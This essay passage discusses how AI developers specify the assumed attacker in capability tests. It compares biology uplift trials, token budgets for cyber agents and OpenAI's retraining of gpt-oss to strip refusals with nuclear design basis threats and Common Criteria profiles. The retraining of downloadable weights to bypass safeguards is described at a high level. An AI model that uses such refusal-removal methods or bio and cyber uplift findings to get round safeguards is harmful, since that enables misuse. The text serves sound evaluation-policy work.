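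New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach and also leaves developers to decide which attackers to consider. An audit requirement would still leave that choice to developers if auditors checked only whether a company followed its own framework, as Anthropic's outside reviewers do. A more useful change would be to require developers to state, next to each threshold, the skill, money, time and access of the attacker they have in mind, though different developers could still choose different attackers.

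## How the assumed attacker changes test results

A law that lets developers choose which attacker their tests assume also gives them some control over the results. Two trials published in early 2026 tested whether language models help novices with biology. They used largely the same models, but one found no clear benefit and the other found a large one.

### Two trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people in a physical laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the tasks.

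The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

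Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it doesn't show that models are useless to novices.

Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley tested novices on written questions and coding problems instead. Their paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found that models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (This is a different Zhang from the one who surveyed the twelve frameworks.) The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

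| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang, Knight and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience; half from biological fields | 10 people, mostly from non-science fields, for most tests; 47 with science or engineering backgrounds for the coding tasks |
| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | At most 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off | Leading models of mid-2025, which sometimes refused |
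| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Questions and coding problems |
| Success | All three core tasks | Correct answers |
| Without models | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With models | 5.2% | Over 17% |

Differences between the models explain little of the gap, because both trials included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which should have made them more helpful, if anything. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap either, because the 95% range for Hong and colleagues' main result ends at a ratio of 2.62, well below 3.5.

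The two groups of novices differed in biology experience. A biology student with a week in a laboratory counted as a novice in one trial, while the other trial's novices included graduates in film and English literature. But on the one task they checked, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that biology experience affected how much models helped. Skill with AI may also matter. Some of Zhang and Knight's participants had experience of evaluating or prompting language models, while Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training. Two in five of Hong and colleagues' participants who had access to models never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

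More time might help people without models catch up, since they can learn from other sources. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But in the written trial, the scores of people without models hardly improved as they kept working, so a few more hours would probably not have closed the gap.

The difference in tasks is the most plausible explanation. A person can score a point on a written test by copying a model's correct answer, but in a laboratory they still have to follow the advice, notice mistakes and recover from them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* therefore reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where AI makes a beginner competent at a complex practical task. Anterola and colleagues see a similar pattern in other evidence, with large gains in information but small and uncertain gains across the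 whole process of building a weapon.

This explanation is still an inference, because nobody gave the same people both kinds of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written and laboratory studies. It recommends separately measuring information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

### Changing the attacker within one study

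Comparisons within the two trials also depend on who the attacker is and what they have. In Hong and colleagues' cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. A developer worried about persistent attackers could reasonably emphasise the second result. But people chose whether to keep attending, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable, and the researchers also tested several other outcomes.

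The number of attackers matters even more. If ten novices each tried the core tasks independently, with the success rates from the trial, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 49% without models and 41% with them, compared with 5 to 7% for a single novice. Adding nine people changes the result far more than access to models did. Real groups could do better by dividing the work, or worse if everyone made the same mistake.

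Giving the attacker information can also remove the benefit of a model. On a long virology task, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers suspect that models would have helped more if participants had needed to find the paper themselves. The comparison is not a clean test of this idea, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

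Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks where the researchers had expert scores, including 27.7% against 22.2% on a virology test. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, whereas novices had up to 90 minutes on that test. The result shows that novices with models and more time can beat experts, but it doesn't show how much the same models would help the experts.

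METR (2026), a post by one of the people who ran the laboratory trial, calls for researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift but warns that these studies will be much harder to design. Until they are done, a developer whose threshold concerns expert teams will have little comparable evidence.

### How much computing the attacker can buy

Adversary definitions usually describe an attacker's skill in more detail than their budget, and almost never specify how much computing power the attacker can buy. On cyber tasks, the amount of computing power can affect test results as much as a year of progress in AI.

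The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect by changing how many tokens an AI agent could use on a task. Tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Agents with more tokens can work longer, check their results and try other approaches.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures ability by the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes in 80% of attempts. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had previously estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months.

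The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In an earlier post, from May 2026, AISI said the longest task in its set was 12 hours long, so the later estimate may extend beyond the tasks it tested. An earlier AISI study with Irregular, a firm that also tests AI on cyber tasks, supports the direction. In that study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

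An attempt with the larger budget of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At similar prices, a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens represents an attacker who gives up after spending about $3 at most. The weakest thief RAND defines, an amateur with up to $1,000, could pay for about 100 attempts at the larger budget's average cost.

In tests on simulated networks, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". Two developers could therefore both assume a low-skilled amateur attacker and still get very different results if one stopped its test at a much smaller token budget.

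AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A developer could place that model on either side of a threshold, depending on how many tokens the test allowed.

An attacker's budget also has to cover repeated attempts. If every 2-million-token attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 25 of them would give a 72% chance of at least one success, using the same 50 million tokens as one long attempt with a 30% chance. But if the 5% average came from a few easy tasks that the model always solved, repeating the hard ones would achieve nothing. Someone attacking a live system may also get caught after a few failures, while someone searching downloaded software for flaws can keep trying. A useful definition would therefore specify the total budget and whether the attacker can retry without detection.

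More tokens don't improve results on every test. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. AISI suggests that agents benefit most from extra tokens when they can check their own work, for example by running code. A detailed computing budget may therefore be essential when defining a cyberattacker but much less important when defining someone who asks a chatbot about biology.

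*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, recommends comparing models over a wide range of matched token budgets. That is right for comparing models, but an attacker's budget should probably be defined in money. Token prices differ between companies and tend to fall, so the same $1,000 will buy a longer attack next year.

### An attacker who can retrain the model

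How a developer releases a model determines what an attacker can do to it. If the developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models for download in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that tests of downloadable models should cover the ways attackers could feasibly modify them.

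*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and perhaps millions of dollars of computing. This attacker is assumed to be able to retrain gpt-oss but not to build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers then acted as the attacker and trained the larger of the two models with OpenAI's best internal methods. They first rewarded it for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They trained one version further on biology with access to a web browser, and another on 264 security puzzles.

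On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. A developer that assumed the attacker was a novice who accepts every refusal would have reported the zero, while one that assumed a skilled attacker would have reported the higher score.

OpenAI still concluded that the retrained model was below its High threshold. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. Retraining hardly improved the model's cyber ability, and the model failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints. On most of the biology tests, another downloadable model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

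OpenAI chose the attacker, ran the tests and wanted to release gpt-oss, so readers have some reason for caution. But the assumed attacker was strong, with training methods few real attackers have. OpenAI also acknowledges that a real attacker might collect more data or build better tools. It did not retrain the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

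These results date from 2025 and are weak evidence of how dangerous current models are. By May 2026, AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of its narrow cyber tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens. In biology, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can begin to operate specialised biological software, which could reduce the expertise a user needs.

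Developers have also continued to release weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that the company's downloadable model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure applies to the model as released and doesn't measure how it would respond after someone retrained it. OpenAI's researchers reduced refusals to almost nothing through retraining.

The baseline has also changed. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the downloadable models of mid-2025. A developer that compares its model with today's downloadable models could release one more dangerous than gpt-oss and still report little added risk, a problem that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

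The gpt-oss tests are a good reason to fit the assumed attacker to the release method. If a regulator required every developer to test only against a novice using a website, the tests would miss the main risk of downloadable weights. Requiring every developer to test against an attacker who retrains the model would make a company that kept its weights secure spend money testing for an attack that nobody could carry out without first stealing them.

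Companies that release weights all face much the same attacker, which weakens the argument for letting each company write its own definition. A regulator could require all of them to test against an attacker with a fixed retraining budget, and use a different attacker for models available only online. The person who retrains a model need not be the one who misuses it, because a novice can download a version that an expert has published with refusals removed.

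Setting the same budget for every company would not make the tests equal, though. A small company might spend as much as OpenAI but retrain its model less skilfully, which would make the model look safer than it is. An outside team with good training methods could avoid this problem by retraining both models.

### Experts, resources and context

*Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, a RAND paper by Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026), points out that the meaning of an evaluation result often depends on design choices that testers leave implicit or document poorly. The studies above suggest that a report should describe its experts, the attacker's resources and the context of the task.

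The definition of an "expert baseline" needs to specify at least the experts' training, time and tools, and the statistic used to summarise their results. In one test, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, which was 54%. In another, it used the experts' most common answer to each question, which was right 80% of the time. A group's most common answer can be more accurate than most of its members' answers, so a model could score below the second baseline and still outperform the typical expert.

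The resources that a test gives participants can make the assumed attacker look stronger or weaker than intended. Hong and colleagues gave novices a working laboratory and did not test whether the novices could obtain materials or set up equipment. The success rates of 5 to 7% could therefore be too high for a person starting with nothing. The trial also could not measure any help that models might give with the untested steps, so it is unclear whether it overstated or understated uplift.

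Some tests set a problem that a real attacker would not face. Epoch AI, a research organisation, criticises a benchmark that asks models to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct version. Wallace and colleagues addressed this in a newer test by asking specialists for procedures not available online. A high score on the newer test is better evidence that the model offers something the attacker could not easily find.

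### What a common definition would repair

Using the same definition of a novice in both biology trials would probably have done little to reduce the difference in their results, because many of Zhang and Knight's participants might have qualified for the laboratory trial, and the tasks and scoring would still have differed. Even specialists can misjudge what a defined attacker can do. In one survey, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the laboratory novices would succeed without AI models, nearly twice the actual rate.

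For cyber tests, a common attacker definition would be more useful if it included a budget for computing and repeated attempts. For downloadable models, it would need to specify whether the attacker can retrain the weights. With these details, readers could at least avoid comparing a test that ends after $3 of spending with one that ends after $60, or a refusal rate with the score of a retrained model.

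Researchers would need a common test to rank two models by how much they help a novice, and detecting small differences would require a large trial. With the laboratory trial's 6.6% success rate as the baseline, they would need about 80 people per group, close to the size of the existing trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points. For a rise of 5 points, they would need over 500 per group.

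A fixed test also becomes less useful over time. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer reveal much about new models, though some difficult ones still do. Public questions can also leak. Some of Zhang and Knight's participants found test questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early.

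Long trials don't fit commercial release schedules, so METR proposes running them separately from releases, ideally every six months, and pooling efforts to build teams to run them. Such a team could test several companies' models with the same group of novices and publish a current baseline. Each developer would still need quicker tests before a release, and could set the attacker's assumed budget and access before seeing the results.

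## How nuclear security and software certification defined attackers

Nuclear regulators and software certifiers had to choose between common and tailored definitions of attackers decades before AI developers did. In nuclear security, the regulator defines the attacker and operators must show that they can defend against it. In software certification, vendors could define an attacker for each product or adopt a definition shared by a class of products.

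### The attacker in American nuclear rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear power plants, requires operators to defend "with high assurance" against a defined attacker, called the design basis threat. Engineers similarly use "design basis" for conditions that a plant must withstand, such as an earthquake of a given strength. According to the NRC, the design basis threat has been in its regulations since 1979.

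The public definition of attackers is in section 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, of the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. It describes people with military training who are willing to kill or be killed and who know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in one group or several, and they carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents. An employee may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the attack. Operators must also defend against an internal threat, bombs carried by land vehicles and boats, and "a cyber attack".

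The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) public definition of attackers describes their skill, knowledge and equipment in detail, but omits how many there are and how large their bombs are. It defines the cyberattacker so broadly that it could be anyone from an amateur to an intelligence agency. The NRC gives operators a more detailed version, which it keeps secret.

The design basis threat marks the limit of what operators must defend against, and the state is responsible for attacks beyond it. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, stresses that this threat is not the strongest attack possible. A provision from 1967 excludes attacks by an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials say it was meant for a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. NRC also leaves defence against attacks from the air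 to the government, although plants must prepare to limit the damage.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends the same division of labour. Its 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, advises governments to set a level of attacker capability above which the state takes over the main responsibility. Such a definition works only if the state prepares for attackers above that level.

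### How NRC tests its plants

A plant operator writes a security plan to defend against the defined attacker and submits it to the NRC for approval. Inspectors then check each year that the plant follows its plan.

Every three years, the NRC also sends a professional team of mock attackers. They try to reach a "target set", the minimum equipment that real attackers would have to disable to cause a release of radioactive material. They can use only the number of people and the weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat. An inspection typically includes three mock attacks over three days.

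NRC therefore specifies the adversary and tests operators against it in nearly the same way. An operator can't pass by assuming weaker intruders, and if the mock attackers reach their target, it can't excuse the failure by saying they were more "sophisticated" than those it had promised to stop. GAO watched one inspection at which the site's ability to defend itself was "at best questionable".

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the same attacker for all plants, so it can combine the results of their mock attacks. Three mock attacks show little about a single plant, but three at each of the 65 sites that the Government Accountability Office counted would give 195 tests, enough to show whether plants in general are improving. AI developers who each test against a different attacker cannot combine their results in this way.

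By November 2005, NRC had used these tests at only 20 of the 65 sites. At one of the inspections GAO observed, a lapse in keeping the planned scenario secret may have let the guards know what to expect.

### The dispute over the 2003 revision

The NRC strengthened the design basis threat in April 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its threat analysts began with intelligence on what terrorists had done elsewhere. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells, and rejected a larger number because they thought the authorities would be more likely to detect a bigger cell before it struck.

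In January 2003, NRC sent a draft to plant owners, other federal agencies and state governments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to several parts. The analysts revised their recommendations, and the commissioners then voted on the final version. GAO reconstructed what happened to the disputed parts.

| Part of the definition | Industry's objections | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
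|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was improbable, and some sites lacked the land to keep vehicles far enough away | The smaller size that industry proposed | Accepted the recommendation |
| Weapons | One would make existing ballistic shielding obsolete; another would cost $1–7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | Removed several, but kept others | Removed two more |
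| Violent insider | $2–8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but let plants reduce the likelihood through background checks, drug tests and other monitoring |

NRC officials told GAO that the analysts' changes came from further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, rather than from the industry's objections. GAO found that the process "created the appearance" that NRC had based changes on what industry considered feasible, but it did not conclude that the officials' explanation was false.

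Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, used stronger language than GAO. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, she told Congress that GAO had detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" on NRC.

The critics' best evidence is a weapon that NRC's analysts kept in the adversary definition despite the industry's objection. The analysts noted that terrorists had used it extensively around the world since the 1970s. The commissioners removed it anyway and gave no reason in the document summarising their decision. In written comments on the removed weapons, one commissioner called them representative of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that the danger had increased but wanted staff to assess whether private guards could reasonably defend against the weapons. Neither argued that terrorists were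 unlikely to have them.

The Department of Energy defines an attacker for its own nuclear sites. It used intelligence about the size of terrorist cells similar to that used by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but its definition for comparable facilities was generally stricter and included weapons that the NRC had left out. Even when a public authority defines the attacker, the result depends heavily on that authority's judgement.

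The NRC was right to consider what private guards can do. Requiring a power company to defeat an army would be unreasonable, and NRC officials pointed out that offensive tactics could take guards beyond what the law allows. The IAEA guide permits governments to adjust the assumed attacker for costs and benefits, and notes that this may lower the attacker's assumed capabilities, whereas caution tends to raise them.

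When this adjustment is made inside the description of the attacker, a reader can't tell whether a weapon is missing because terrorists are unlikely to have it or because plants can't afford to stop it. One commissioner suggested a better approach, in which NRC would keep the larger vehicle bomb in the definition but exempt sites without enough land and require them to protect against a smaller one. The record would then show both the danger and which plants had less protection than it called for. Google DeepMind is similarly open in its framework about weighing cost against the danger of theft by states.

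GAO recommended that NRC keep its threat analysts out of consultations with industry, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what private guards can reasonably defend against. NRC officials said they had already changed their process to separate analysis from consultation. They objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, but that discretion had made the 2003 decisions hard to check.

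### Comparison behind closed doors

NRC keeps secret the size of the bomb that plants must withstand, because an attacker who knew it would know to build a larger one. It also withholds security plans and the results of mock attacks from the public, which GAO says made it difficult for the agency to ease concerns about security.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make comparisons that the public can't. Someone who learns that two plants passed their inspections knows that both were tested against the attacker the NRC defines, but not whether that attacker was a group of five people or fifty.

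In 2005, Congress ordered NRC to revise the definition through public rulemaking and to consider 12 factors, including large explosives and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The proposed changes included attacks by several coordinated teams, attacks from the water, and a vehicle bomb timed to coincide with an assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The final rule, NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, made requirements similar to those in the secret 2003 orders generally applicable. The public could therefore comment on the kinds of attack, but not on the attacker numbers and weapons that the industry had disputed.

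Publishing the definition of the attacker should be less risky in AI security than in nuclear security. An attacker who knows what size of bomb a barrier is designed to withstand can defeat it with a larger one, but a thief can't work out which attack would succeed from the EU code's description of ten professionals with €1 million.

Comparison across borders is even harder, because the IAEA leaves each country to define its own design basis threat. The IAEA's leaflet *Design basis threat helps strengthen physical protection systems* offers only a consistent basis for requirements "within a State". The IAEA's guide also lets governments tailor the attacker definition to a site's location and design, so two plants in the same country may have to defend against different attackers.

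### Stale definitions and ceilings

NRC staff review the terrorist threat every six months, but by 2006 the agency had revised the design basis threat only twice since the late 1970s, both times after attacks. It added vehicle bombs after two incidents in 1993, when terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and an intruder drove into a nuclear plant. A truck bomb had already killed 241 American service members in Beirut ten years earlier.

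The IAEA guide suggests a review every 12 to 18 months. It warns that security systems designed only for known threats may fail against future ones, and advises governments to consider credible abilities that attackers have not yet demonstrated. Regulators will struggle to follow this advice because expensive protection is hard to justify against attacks nobody has carried out.

Operators also need time to adjust to a new definition. After the 2003 revision, the commissioners said they expected a period of "regulatory stability" for this reason. The industry estimated that it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security since September 2001, and a plant can't move its vehicle barriers every year. AI developers can change software filters much faster, but would face a similar delay if a new definition required different buildings or hardware.

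As of July 2026, the NRC's public definition mentions land and water vehicles but not drones, which the IAEA guide lists among devices for attacking from a distance. Outsiders can't tell whether the secret version covers drones.

Requiring operators to defend against a defined attacker can also limit security, or even reduce it. Once an operator can stop that attacker, the rules give it little reason to spend more. According to a footnote in the IAEA guide, an operator might remove existing protections if the design basis threat does not include the attackers they would stop.

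Mock attacks can hide a nuclear plant's weakness against stronger attackers, because a team limited to the weapons in the design basis threat will never discover what a stronger team could do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved an option to test plants against attackers beyond that threat, but it was voluntary and open only to plants that had clearly defeated the attackers in their first two mock attacks.

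Some operators do more than they are required to. GAO found that one site had voluntarily installed intrusion detectors on its outer perimeter. The IAEA guide also gives governments a reason to plan ahead: designing a new plant for a stronger attacker may cost less than upgrading it later.

### Security targets and protection profiles

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. A vendor pays an approved laboratory to evaluate its product, and a government body reviews the work and issues the certificate.

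The laboratory judges the product against a security target, which the vendor writes for that product. The security target describes the product's security functions, the threats they counter, and assumptions about the product's users and surroundings. These assumptions can make the evaluation much easier. For example, if the security target assumes that only trusted people can reach the product, the laboratory does not have to consider attacks by anyone else.

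A protection profile sets out the same kind of information for a whole class of products, such as operating systems. Governments or groups of users usually write it, and vendors can then claim that their security targets conform to it. Customers need to read these documents because, in Shapiro's example from *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, a vendor can earn a good rating for a program that very reliably turns the screen red when the customer needs one that always turns it black.

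The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) runs from 1 to 7 and expresses how much confidence the evaluation gives that a product meets its requirements, whatever those requirements are. Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, points out that a higher level is better if two products were evaluated against the same profile. Customers can't learn anything useful from the level without knowing the profile.

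Many vendors did not use a shared profile. In the blog reply *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) says that profiles had not caught on as their supporters had expected. They were optional, and writing them took independent groups a lot of time and effort.

### Windows 2000 and the non-hostile user

Microsoft used a shared profile for Windows 2000. The American certification body was the National Information Assurance Partnership, run jointly by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency (NSA). Its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000*, dated 25 October 2002, identifies the laboratory as Science Applications International Corporation. The product was rated EAL4, with an added requirement for a systematic way of fixing flaws, according to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme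 and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*. Four days after the report's date, Microsoft (2002) told customers they would have "an independent, standard validation" of the system's security features.

The National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". It covers only inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security and explicitly excludes determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. It also assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, that users cooperate, and that any other computer the system communicates with is under the same management.

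An ordinary office computer in 2002 violated the last assumption as soon as it connected to the internet. The certificate may have been accurate, but few customers used Windows in the environment it described.

The assumptions were also old. The NSA derived the profile from one class of a Department of Defense standard dated December 1985, when few offices were connected to the internet. The profile stayed valid until December 2009, according to the sec-certs online register entry *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d*.

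Shapiro translated the profile into plain English as advice not to connect the computer to the internet, use email or install software from anyone the customer did not fully trust. His conclusion that the government had certified that Windows was inadequate goes too far, because the evaluation showed only that Windows met a weak set of requirements. It did not show that Windows would fail a stronger set, even if Shapiro had other reasons to expect that.

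Shapiro also exaggerates when he writes that EAL4 shows "absolutely nothing" about the quality of the software. The NSA's profile sets a lower minimum, EAL3, and still requires independent testing and vulnerability analysis. He was developing a rival operating system, which he expected to reach EAL7.

Shapiro's criticism of the assumed user still holds whether or not Microsoft chose an easy test. He acknowledges that the NSA's profile was the most complete one available for operating systems, and that commercial systems based on Unix were no better. The shared profile itself assumed a weak attacker, so if a competitor had been certified under it, customers could have compared the two products but would have learned nothing about how either would hold up against determined hackers.

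The profile's wording made this harder for customers to see, because it describes an environment of friendly users as having a "moderate level of risk". In a mailing-list message, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) calls the word "moderate" very unfortunate and blames "grade inflation". He thinks the Common Criteria community feared that people would find assurance impossibly difficult, so it modestly exaggerated how effective the levels were.

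The definition was at least public, and Shapiro was debating its wording with other specialists four days after Microsoft's announcement. Critics of the NRC had to wait almost three years for the GAO's report, and could read only the unclassified version.

### Scoring an attack

The evaluators' manual for the Common Criteria also has a more precise way to describe an attacker. Under version 3.1, which came out after the Windows 2000 certificate, evaluators score what an attack requires on five factors and add up the points to get a total called the attack potential.

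| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layperson 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

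An attack with a total below 10 is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A product resists attackers of a given rating if every workable attack within its security target has a higher rating.

Suppose that the easiest way to read an encrypted drive takes an expert a month. The expert needs design documents that the vendor shares only under a confidentiality agreement (restricted knowledge), moderate access to the drive, and specialised laboratory equipment. In the order of the table, the score is

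$$4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 21.$$

The attack requires High attack potential, so the drive resists attackers up to Moderate. If someone publishes the design documents and the equipment becomes cheap enough for any electronics shop to sell, the scores for knowledge and equipment both fall to 0, and the total falls to 14. The drive then resists attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic, although the drive itself hasn't changed, so a score is useful only with a date.

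Adding the points also hides differences between attackers. An attack that takes a layperson more than six months with easy access scores 20. So does one that takes an expert two weeks with easy access, sensitive design information and specialised equipment. A drive that erases itself after ten wrong passwords might stop the layperson but not the expert. RAND's five levels hide similar differences by combining money, skill and access, but an evaluator who reports the score for each of the five factors lets the reader see which kind of attacker the product can stop.

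An evaluation's result depends on what the security target leaves out, however carefully the laboratory scores the attacks. If the target's assumptions include honest administrators, the laboratory won't count an attack by a dishonest one, even if the attack is easy enough to score 0.

### The American move to shared profiles

In the years after 2009, the American certification body largely stopped certifying products only against their vendors' own security targets and required them to conform to an approved profile for their class of product. The newer profiles replaced the general assurance levels with specific tests for each requirement, so that different laboratories would examine products in much the same way. In 2014, the countries that recognise one another's certificates agreed to limit recognition to assurance level EAL2 unless the certificate was based on a jointly developed profile.

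This moved American certification closer to a common test. A customer who compares two certified firewalls can now expect that both met the same requirements and went through similar checks. Vendors lost some freedom, because a product with an unusual design may not fit any approved profile. A committee also has to update the profile before laboratories can test for a new kind of attack.

The content of the profiles also improved. The later American profile for general-purpose operating systems covers attackers on the network and malicious input from compromised applications, which the 1999 profile did not. But it still assumes that administrators are not hostile. This assumption is understandable because administrators need enough control over a system to disable most of its protections, but it means that certification under the profile does not show that a product can resist a dishonest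 administrator.

### When everyone has the same gap

A shared definition gives everyone who relies on it the same blind spots. If the NRC's definition leaves out a weapon that terrorists have, they may be able to use it successfully against any plant. If each operator defined the attackers it prepares for, some might have prepared for that weapon.

This is not always an argument against a shared definition. Suppose ten AI developers each write their own definition, and each has an independent 20% chance of overlooking a certain kind of attack. A regulator who wrote one definition for all of them would also have a 20% chance of overlooking it.

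| | Ten separate definitions | One shared definition |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of exposed developers | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one is exposed | 89% | 20% |
| Chance that all ten are exposed | About 1 in 10 million | 20% |

If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, the shared definition is much safer. One failure could be enough in the case of stolen weights, since a thief needs only one sufficiently dangerous model. Separate definitions are safer if the worst outcome requires many failures at once, as an attack that disables every major operating system would.

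Real developers' mistakes are correlated because they hire from the same companies, read the same research and copy one another's frameworks. Their separate definitions would therefore protect against a common failure less well than the example suggests. A regulator can consult more people than any one developer and may have access to classified intelligence, but one lobbying campaign can weaken the definition for everyone.

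A regulator can reduce the danger of shared gaps by treating its defined attacker as a minimum, as the EU's code does, and letting developers add others. The IAEA's warning about removed protections suggests that merely allowing additions won't be enough. The regulator could also let some testers go beyond the defined attacker at every company, including those that barely passed the ordinary test, and use their findings to revise the definition.

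## A proposed common taxonomy with six attributes

No law yet defines a common attacker for the misuse of AI models, and the NRC's experience shows how contested such a definition can become. A common vocabulary would be less demanding for developers, who would still choose their own attackers. Zhang proposes such a vocabulary in the master's project that surveyed the twelve frameworks.

The vocabulary has six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. Before running a test, a developer would pick a tier on each attribute. The resulting profile would guide who takes part, how long they have and how much they can spend. Zhang wrote the vocabulary mainly for developers who release weights for download, since they can't undo a mistaken release, but it can describe attackers targeting any model.

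### Measuring from different zeros

The starting point for measuring uplift depends on the actor. If one laboratory tests first-year students and another tests experienced virologists, both may report a gain of ten percentage points, and readers will think they got the same result. Zhang describes this as measuring from different zeros. He concludes that readers need to know the actor to interpret a result reliably, and need a common way to specify the actor to compare results across laboratories.

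The problem is worse than the metaphor suggests. Someone who knows that one thermometer has its zero at the freezing point of water and another at absolute zero can convert between them, but uplift has no such conversion, as the invented example of Laboratories A and B showed.

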